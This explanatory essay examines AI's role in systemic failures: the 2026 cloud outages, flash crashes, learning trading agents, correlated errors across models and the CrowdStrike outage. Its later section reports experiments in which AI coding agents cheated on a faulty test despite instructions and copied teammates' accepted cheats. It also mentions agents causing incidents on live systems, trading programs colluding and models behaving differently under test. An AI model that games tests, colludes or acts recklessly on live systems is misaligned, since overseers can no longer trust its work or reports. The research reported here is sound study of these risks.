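Politicians and commentators suspected AI almost immediately. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested on 16 November that AI systems that can write and change code might be contributing to the outages. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns everywhere and tend to read coincidences as conspiracies. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb said that the incidents had very little in common and that "no one notices when things go right".

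The suspicion could mean that AI wrote the faulty code, found the security flaws that companies then patched in a hurry, or acted on live systems as an agent. The evidence for each is different.

#### AI-written code

On 13 November Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. That wording is broad enough to cover AI-written code, but Microsoft issued the statement before finishing its review, when it was blaming a network capacity upgrade. Castro (2026), in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*, reports Microsoft's later position that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage, which does not directly address who or what wrote the July change. Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it sells AI coding tools,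 but nobody has produced evidence that contradicts its account.

Proof that an AI wrote the defect behind an outage would not show that AI makes outages more likely. If AI generates three quarters of a company's new code, it should write about three quarters of the new bugs even if it is exactly as reliable as the engineers it replaced. Showing that AI makes outages more likely would require evidence that its code has a higher rate of serious faults per change, or that companies now make so many more changes that the total number of serious faults rises anyway.

 

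Walker reports that faster coding has strained the review of new software. But the July defect got through because of a gap in testing, and the load tests would have missed it whether a person or a model had written it. Fong-Jones goes further and says the outages had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". The stated causes are consistent with her view, though several, such as JPMorgan's "software bug", are too vague to rule out AI-written code.

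#### Hurried patching

AI can also contribute to outages by finding real software flaws. Models have found thousands in recent months, and attackers can use models to find the same ones, so companies have to install more fixes with less time to test each. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that officials had looked closely at the outages and believed they occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. Deutscher also quotes Prince Kohli, a software executive, who says companies often deploy fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems.

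Clayton's explanation has the most official support, but it fits the stated causes poorly. Apple's internal update could have been a security patch, but the flight stop began with routers and a new fibre circuit, and Workday's outage began with a mistaken connection. Microsoft's defect arrived in an update, but the published explanations do not describe that update as a fix for a flaw found by AI. Clayton may have information that the companies have not made public. Without it, his explanation is a reasonable hypothesis about outages in general but a weak one about most of these.

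The hypothesis would be hard to reject on one week's evidence. Microsoft's defect caused no trouble for more than three months, until the right conditions arose, so a bad patch from this autumn might not cause trouble until 2027. Patching also affects how many organisations fail together, as well as the number of initial faults. If thousands install the same faulty fix at once, they can all fail, as happened after a CrowdStrike update in 2024. Delaying a patch is also risky, because it leaves a known flaw open to attackers.

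#### Agents acting on live systems

An agent with permission to change a live system can cause an outage directly. Landymore reports that Meta and Amazon have both had critical incidents after an AI agent malfunctioned or someone used one recklessly. Better models would help with malfunctions, while tighter permissions would help with both malfunctions and reckless use. Landymore doesn't give the sizes of the incidents, so they are evidence that agents can cause serious failures, but not that those failures are larger than the ones people cause.

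An outage caused by ordinary automation is better documented. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, ran a simple cleanup program with broad permissions to remove unused blocks of internet addresses. Haranas (2026) explains in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that the program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those customers had brought to the service, before engineers reversed the change. The outage lasted six hours. Haranas mentions no AI in the incident.

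Unlike the cleanup job, an AI agent might have noticed that deleting everything made no sense, but it might also have found a plausible reason to go ahead. Either way, the possible damage depended on how much the program could change before a person or another program stopped it. Cloudflare has promised safeguards to limit such damage, including better monitoring for unusually widespread changes.

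Microsoft now plans to use more AI agents to help engineers diagnose outages and sift through data, and it wants to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour. An agent that only reads logs could make a system easier to understand without tightening its coupling, and might have helped with the scattered data that slowed engineers in November. But the delay also came from writing a new fix and bringing servers back under a large backlog of traffic, and an agent could speed up that work only if Microsoft let it change the live system.

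## Flash crashes and automated trading

In a flash crash, a price falls sharply without news to explain it, then mostly recovers, all within minutes.

Most exchanges run an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose the book for a share holds buy orders for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.50. Someone who sells 100 shares gets $10.00 each. Someone who sells 300 at once uses up all three orders and leaves the last price at $9.50, although nothing about the company has changed. This book has little liquidity, meaning that even a small sale moves the price a lot. Market makers supply liquidity by offering both to buy and to sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices. They can cancel their offers in a fraction of a second, and often do when prices move in ways they can't explain.

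A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price set now. Investors use futures on a share index to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. In 2010 the most active of these in the United States was the E-Mini S&P 500. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, valued outstanding futures on the main US share indices at about $360 billion, compared with about $13 trillion for US shares.

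### 6 May 2010

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the crash together. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Markets were already nervous on May 6, 2010. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) mentions worsening economic news from Europe and says that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

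| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb much of the early selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell what they have bought, and the futures fall about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and the futures fall another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
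| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures start to recover |
| About 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices |
| 2:51 | The mutual fund company's program finishes |

The program's rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the program's own sales led other people to trade, which made it sell faster. If each contract it sold led others to trade k more within a minute, the program would respond by selling 0.09k more. In the branching model, λ would then be 0.09k, which reaches 1 when k is about 11. High-frequency traders can raise k by passing the same contracts back and forth, even if no one wants to hold those contracts. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these traders accounted for about 49% of all volume but bought only about 200 contracts net, according to FOW's *Big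 E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The order was limited to 75,000 contracts, so the loop could change how fast the program sold but not how much. The program took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

By the time of the pause, buy orders for the E-Mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. These orders covered about 1,100 contracts, while the program still had about 40,000 to sell. Trading volume was very high, so the market looked liquid by the only measure the program used.

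The pause came from a safeguard called stop logic at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can set off the next. IFM (2011) describes how stop logic prevents a chain of these sales. When the sales would push the price outside a set range, the exchange stops completing trades but still lets people enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the five-second pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. The timing supports this because the futures hit their low just as the pause began. But this was only one pause, and buyers might have returned anyway.

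By then, a second crisis was under way in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* reports that, as a result, participants withdrew, liquidity evaporated and some securities traded at absurd prices. Some market makers, required to keep an offer in the book at all times, had placed offers to buy at a penny that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real orders had gone, automatic sell orders reached these offers.

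Regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, and exchanges cancelled them. CME Group wanted to end penny offers and have cancellation rules set in advance. Uncertainty about cancellation can deter buyers, because someone who buys at a low price and sells elsewhere could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the shares. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

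### The dispute over causes

The exchange, CME, rejected the emphasis on one order, which it considered legitimate hedging. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, put the day's E-Mini volume at 5.7 million contracts, so the order was about 1.3% of the total. But the seller needed buyers willing to hold the contracts, and most of the volume came from traders who meant to resell them within minutes.

Public suspicion fell on high-frequency traders. In slides for *The Flash Crash*, the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues summarise their study, which used records that identify who made each trade. They found that these firms traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, and concluded that the firms did not cause the crash. Kyle, one of the team, adds in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the firms' holdings were too small to cause or prevent the crash. They held about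 3,300 contracts at most, compared with 75,000 in the large order. He also says that their selling made the fall worse and that their rapid trading sped up the large order. The public was therefore partly right, because the firms' usual behaviour did harm that day, though it was harmless on most others.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), emphasise the links between markets. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences, were buying cheap futures and selling shares. On Menkveld and Yueshen's account, this spread the fall to the stock market but also helped to absorb it, because buyers of shares were indirectly taking on some of the selling in futures. The two found that this arbitrage broke down during the crash, which left only the futures market's own buyers to absorb the selling there.

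In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept, a practice called spoofing, which makes a market seem to have more sellers than it does. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His program ran for more than two hours on 6 May 2010, but it was off by about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest fall. It may have helped drive buyers away earlier, but it can't explain the last few minutes of the fall.

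These accounts mostly describe different parts of one sequence. A large order entered a thin market, and fast trading and broken links between markets made prices fall much further than they would have from the order alone. Chilton seems right that there was "no one culprit", but the large order is still the most likely trigger. The main programs did what their owners had set them to do, so almost nothing had malfunctioned, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

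### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a malfunction at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC explained how this happened in a later order against the company.

Knight was updating the software that sent customers' orders to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. When the market opened, orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The function was meant to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 engineers had moved the counter used to stop it, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

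Knight's staff received automatic emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Its engineers then misread the problem and made it worse, as operators had at Three Mile Island. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too.

Some share prices moved sharply, but other traders took the opposite side of Knight's orders, usually at a profit, and most of the market carried on. Investors rescued Knight within days with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the next year. The seriousness of the initial fault was a poor guide to how far prices would fall. Knight's severe malfunction mostly affected the firm itself, whereas the market-wide fall in 2010 was set off by a program that was working.

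### Why the lasting losses were small

If a share drops from $40 to $30 and recovers ten minutes later, an owner who didn't sell has lost nothing. Someone who sold 100 shares at the bottom has lost $1,000 to the buyer. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest on 6 May, and a fall of that size across a $13 trillion market is a paper loss of more than $1 trillion. But only about $56 billion of shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00. Even if every trade had been priced 10% too low, sellers would have lost $5.6 billion, nearly all of it to buyers. Most of the $460 million that Knight lost also went to the firms that traded with it.

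The damage from a flash crash depends on whether prices recover before anyone has to act on them. Suppose a fund has bought $100 million of shares with $90 million of borrowed money. A 10% fall wipes out the fund's own stake, and if the price stays down, its lenders will sell the shares, which pushes the price down further. Few lenders act within ten minutes, but many act within a day. A crash just before the close could therefore do far more damage than one at 2:45, because the amount of cash investors had to find overnight might be based on the low prices.

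Losses would also last if the ruined firm owed money to many others, as a large bank does, or if the low prices were correct. In the much costlier 2008 crisis, many of the loans were bad, and a five-second pause could not have brought the buyers back. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could either raise the risk to the whole system or help stabilise it, depending partly on how participants respond to one another. Severity depends mostly on whether AI turns short falls into long ones.

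*Ex Machina* simulates two kinds of AI investor deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Withdrawals can force the fund to sell at bad prices, so each investor has more reason to leave if others are leaving. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, coordinated with one another but withdrew too early and too often, which made the fund more fragile. Language models followed theory more closely, but their expectations of what the others would do varied. ECB researchers suggest that giving each model some private, imperfect information about the fund's health could make its decisions more predictable.

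### Speculators that learn to make bubbles

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed rules that people had written. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji on programs that find their own strategies. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of situation and action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table with the result.

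In the first set of experiments, several such programs received information about an asset's value and traded on it. Each could make more money in the short term by trading aggressively, but if all did so they would reduce one another's profits. The programs often learned to hold back, as a cartel would, without communicating. When the market had little random noise, they learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When it had a lot of noise, they held back because a few unlucky results had taught them to avoid good strategies. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity", and both made the market less liquid.

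The later experiments gave the speculators a planning module, so that they could estimate how today's trades would affect tomorrow's opportunities. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes the other participants: investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every error. The speculators learned to work together as follows:

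1. Good news arrives, and they all buy heavily, which pushes the price above the asset's true value.
2. Trend-following investors see the rise and buy too.
3. The speculators sell to them in a coordinated way, and the price falls back.

They can also use the same scheme to push prices down, starting from bad news. In his talk slides, Goldstein (2026) describes the last step as a crash-like reversal.

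Such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Once a bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the group has little way to punish a member that cheated. The programs overcame both problems, again without communicating, by using rules that tied their behaviour to price thresholds. But the destabilising result appeared when trend-following was strong and there were few speculators. Coordination would presumably be much harder with thousands of competing speculators.

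Goldstein thinks such results should carry over to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in an experiment. This is reasonable for a program that consists mostly of a table of numbers, but less so for language models, because some of them behave differently in tests and in real use, as Breeden noted at the same conference. For any kind of agent, the results also depend on which other investors the researchers put in the market and how strongly those investors chase trends.

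### When it pays to join the herd

Aldridge (2026) studies a simpler form of feedback in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*. In each period, the price change is the sum of a push of size β from traders and a random news shock of typical size s. Traders push in the direction of the last price move in a herding market and against it in the opposite kind of market.

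If β equals s, a fall in the herding market has an 84% chance of being followed by another, and a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. In the other market, the chance is 16% and a run lasts 1.2 periods. The two markets have exactly the same volatility and frequency of large falls, so a regulator would have to check how often one move follows another in the same direction to tell them apart. If the push is only a tenth of the size of the news, about 2,700 periods are enough to identify its direction with 95% confidence. With hourly data, that is almost four months, during which the mix of traders could change.

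Aldridge then lets profit-seeking agents choose whether to trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against it always loses money in this model, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. Trading with it earns more as more agents do it, so the outcome depends on how many follow the herd at the start. When 15% of the agents did, learning reduced their share to under 1%. When 40% did, learning raised it to 98%, and the average run of price falls lengthened to 3.6 periods, from 2.6 with the original herd alone.

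Market makers help because they earn a fee for taking the other side of trades. But they all leave at once when the capital following the herd passes a threshold, 0.51 in Aldridge's example, and return only when it has fallen below 0.21. Liquidity can stay low long after the conditions that drove them out have eased, which is one way a short crash could become a long one. The effect on prices is modest in this example, where the average run of falls lengthens from 3.0 to 3.4 periods. The model leaves out investors who buy when a share looks cheap relative to the company's earnings, though real stock markets have them.

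Aldridge compared the theory with two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies and found no net feedback in either direction. Large hourly falls clustered slightly, but she attributes this to volatile periods rather than herding. The data are a fair test of slow herding, but they are poorly suited to studying flash crashes because the entire 2010 crash would fit inside one hourly observation.

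### Language models as traders

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models trading in simulated auctions reproduced familiar human biases and produced price bubbles. The models' reasoning, which the researchers could read, referred explicitly to those biases. The researchers report that the models act on their beliefs more consistently than small investors do, so a model's biased belief may affect prices more than a small investor's. It is not yet known whether the same happens when people and AI trade together.

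These bubbles and the disagreement in *Ex Machina* suggest that whether AI traders herd depends on both the type of AI and the type of market. Models that share human biases might all buy into the same bubble, while models with different beliefs about one another might fail to act together even when they should.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that as more investors adopt AI, prices become more accurate on ordinary days but the risk of extreme falls grows at an increasing rate. This prediction is closer to the five-premise argument. On a frequency–severity curve, small pricing errors would become rarer and crashes more common, so a calm record would be misleading. The prediction follows from the model's assumptions about how similar AI strategies are, and nobody has yet shown it in a real market.

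### The Bank of England's warnings

On 30 June 2026, Breeden said only that agents that respond alike "could" amplify price swings, especially if their objectives drift from their original goals or from those of public policy. She mentioned a "market meltdown" only when asking whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused one. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) puts "meltdowns" in its headline, which makes the danger sound more definite than she did. The Bank is also running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

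Jonathan Hall has warned about this for longer. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he asked whether firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he was worried about "deep trading agents" that might collude or amplify shocks. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. In the November 2026 warning that Jakubowski reports, he named volatility, collusion and a loss of liquidity as risks. All of these statements concern what AI agents could do.

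Breeden, Goldstein and Aldridge cite no real crash traced to AI agents, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Euronext reports a survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents, though in trading they used them mostly for lower-risk tasks. Goldstein points out that no available data show which traders rely on which algorithms. Even after the 2010 flash crash, when investigators could see who had made each trade, they took almost five months to publish their findings, and prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao.

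## Algorithmic monoculture and correlated errors

Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, so that 10 fail on an average day. If the failures are independent, the number stays near 10. It reaches 20 about once in 300 days, and 30 about once in five million. Now suppose that all the firms rely on one component and fail only when it does. The average is still 10 a day, but no firm fails on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day.

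An insurer that pays £1 million for each failure would pay about the same total over the decades whether the failures were independent or shared. But it would need £1 billion in reserve for shared failures, while £30 million would almost always cover independent ones.

Firms can all fail together even if they share only part of their risk. If the shared component accounts for a tenth of each firm's risk, about nine firms fail on most days, much as in the independent case, but all 1,000 still fail together about once every three years. These joint failures add a bump at 1,000 to the frequency–severity curve. The bump can appear even where λ is zero and cascades are impossible, because no failure has to cause another.

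Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms or models. The third premise of the argument about AI is that monoculture makes their errors coincide, as errors do for the firms that share a component.

### Backups that share a cause

Nuclear engineers calculate the effect of common-cause failures with a simple method called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every similar component at once, and that the rest are independent. The table shows how often all of a plant's backup pumps fail together if each one fails 1% of the time.

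| Backup pumps | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With three pumps, ignoring the shared causes makes the plant look 1,000 times safer than it is. A fourth pump of the same kind is almost useless, and the money would be better spent reducing β, for example by buying a pump of a different design. The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable only two of the three pumps. It also needs a value for β, which engineers estimate from records of past failures.

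For language models, the closest equivalent to such a record is a test on which many models answer the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. Chen explains this with a formula of the same form as the beta-factor model, in which every model gets some questions wrong and the models err independently on the rest. A company that puts each question to several models and takes a vote can't reduce its error rate below the share of questions that every model gets wrong, however many models it adds.

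Researchers usually report the average correlation between the errors of pairs of models. Chen used those correlations to predict that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, but the actual figure was about 2.5 times as high. There was no gap for two models, and it grew as the group got larger.

How often each pair of models fails together doesn't determine how often the whole group does. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But suppose instead that either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, with the four possible combinations equally likely. Each model is still wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are still independent, but all three are wrong on one question in four.

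How often models all fail together also depends on whether they are given answers to choose from. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10. With dozens of models choosing from a short list, at least one will usually pick the right answer, even if only by luck. Real work seldom comes with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together. However, every model may fail on a question simply because it is hard, and a panel of independent human experts might fail on it too.

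### How alike the errors are

Two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. This matters in a market, where one trader's mistaken purchase can offset another's mistaken sale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

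Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, errors will become rarer but more likely to coincide as AI improves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may choose them for that reason.

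Later studies use ordinary correlations, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers 568 forecasting questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares errors across 62 tasks. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had 15 models judge whether statements were true.

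| Source | Whose errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Different small models | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Models from the same family | 0.36 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Models from different families | 0.26 |
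| *Response drift* | A large group of weaker models | 0.90 |
| *Response drift* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |

The rows come from different tasks and methods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show that there is no single answer to how alike models are. Claude and Gemini made very similar errors in forecasting but almost unrelated ones on the 62 tasks, where they were also the two most accurate models. Finding almost unrelated errors in the two most accurate models goes against the pattern Kim and colleagues found. Finding out whether two models would fail together in a particular job requires testing them on that job.

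If N forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand are equivalent to only 1.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation among people at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, and a thousand are equivalent to 5. Human experts also share errors with each other, so replacing them with AI makes an existing problem worse.

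Companies often have one model check another's work, and it seems obvious that the checker should come from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helps less than expected. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false statement with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If a model and its checker each have an error rate of 10%, with a correlation of 0.36, they share an error on 4.2% of false statements. Replacing the checker with one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. But if the new checker has an error rate of 15%, the figure rises to 4.3%, which cancels the benefit. In the experiments, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by one method of reading the models' judgements, and 8.4% within families and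 8.9% across them by another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing particular pairs is better than relying on the makers' names.

### Harm without a shock

People usually worry that a monoculture can fail all at once, as when one disease destroys a crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

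In one model of algorithmic monoculture, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, picking in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's staff, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of imperfect rankings, let the staff put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's new employee is then:

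| Choice of method | Value to each firm |
|---|---|
| Both use their staff | 6.21 |
| One uses the algorithm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had both relied on their staff. This is because the firm that picks second must take the next name on the same list, whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, instead of using an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, however good the staff are, there is an algorithm more accurate than them that has this effect.

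The loss in this example is only half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best applicant first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both results concern average quality, so they have little bearing on large accidents.

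In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) were more concerned with who bears the errors. If three companies each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, fewer than 1% of applicants are wrongly rejected by all three. If the companies use the same program, all three wrongly reject the same 20%. They measure this effect by dividing the actual share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent. In this example, the ratio is 25.

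They found that training different models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Two companies can therefore share a model without making the same decisions, so market share alone is an unreliable measure of monoculture.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Yet applicants who were hired were happiest with their jobs when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

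### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest recent example of a shared failure involved ordinary software, a CrowdStrike security program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to the data the program uses. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the program expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. When the program tried to read the extra field, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

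TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems got stuck restarting. Many were working again within hours, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of them to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The update crashed each computer directly, so the crashes themselves were not a cascade. Cutting the connections between companies after the update arrived would not have saved any computers. A spare server was no help if it ran the same program and had received the same update, just as a fourth pump is no help against a shared cause. Data centres that all disconnect from the grid at the same dip in voltage also fail from a shared cause. The Exchange Online outage of November 2026 combined a shared defect with a cascade.

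CrowdStrike's failure also did less harm than it might have because computers crashed and everybody noticed at once. When an AI model makes a mistake, it usually still gives a confident answer, so the error is harder to notice. If thousands of companies relied on a model with a blind spot, they could go on making the same bad decision for months. Comparing their decisions would falsely reassure them, because the decisions would match.

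### Shared causes and contagion

When many AI agents misbehave at the same time, they may share a flaw, or they may be copying one another. The difference matters to an operator because isolating the agents stops the copying but doesn't fix a shared flaw.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated the two in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were instructed not to trick the tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

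When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents used the same model and faced the same kind of faulty test, so a shared flaw can't explain the difference.

Marking the cheat as rejected only partly deterred other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it, having seen a method that worked. A warning from an honest agent was more effective if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been accepted, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

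Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always behaved honestly. On one problem, the share of the other 191 agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

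Contagion explains only part of this cheating. About 21 agents per network (11% of 191) cheated in the first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them must have cheated for another reason. Vaid found in a separate experiment that seeing honest teammates fail the test can be enough to prompt cheating. On a second problem, no other agent cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater. The shared problem tempted agents to cheat, and copying then spread the cheating further.

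Monoculture can make contagion worse, because agents built on the same model are susceptible to the same bad example. Every agent in Vaid's networks used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, in contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network that mixed the two models would probably have a lower λ, just as vaccinating some people slows the spread of a disease, but Vaid did not test one. The experiments also cover only programming tasks with a faulty test, so they don't show how readily agents would copy a dangerous trade or a bad change to a server.

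### A model of AI-managed wealth

In finance, people can share models, share trading rules or copy one another. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tries to work out which of these matters most by simulating a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The simulation starts from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades then push prices up or down.

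Each day, every agent goes through the same steps:

1. It forms a view of each share, partly from its underlying model and partly from the client's circumstances.
2. It chooses how much of each share the client should hold. It updates this choice only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large price moves.
3. It applies automatic risk rules. Half of the agents hold fewer shares when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve their client's holdings after a loss of 15%.
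4. It trades at once.

Kohli based the model providers' market shares on data on chatbot use, in which one provider had 80.5%. Because the models also partly agree with one another, the agents' combined views vary as much as those of about two independent investors. Splitting the clients equally among any number of providers would raise that equivalent number of investors to at most 3.5.

Kohli measured the five-day market fall, due to the agents alone, that only 1% of periods exceed. This fall grew from 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. It did not grow when the agents' models became more concentrated, although one would expect a market with so few independent opinions to crash more often.

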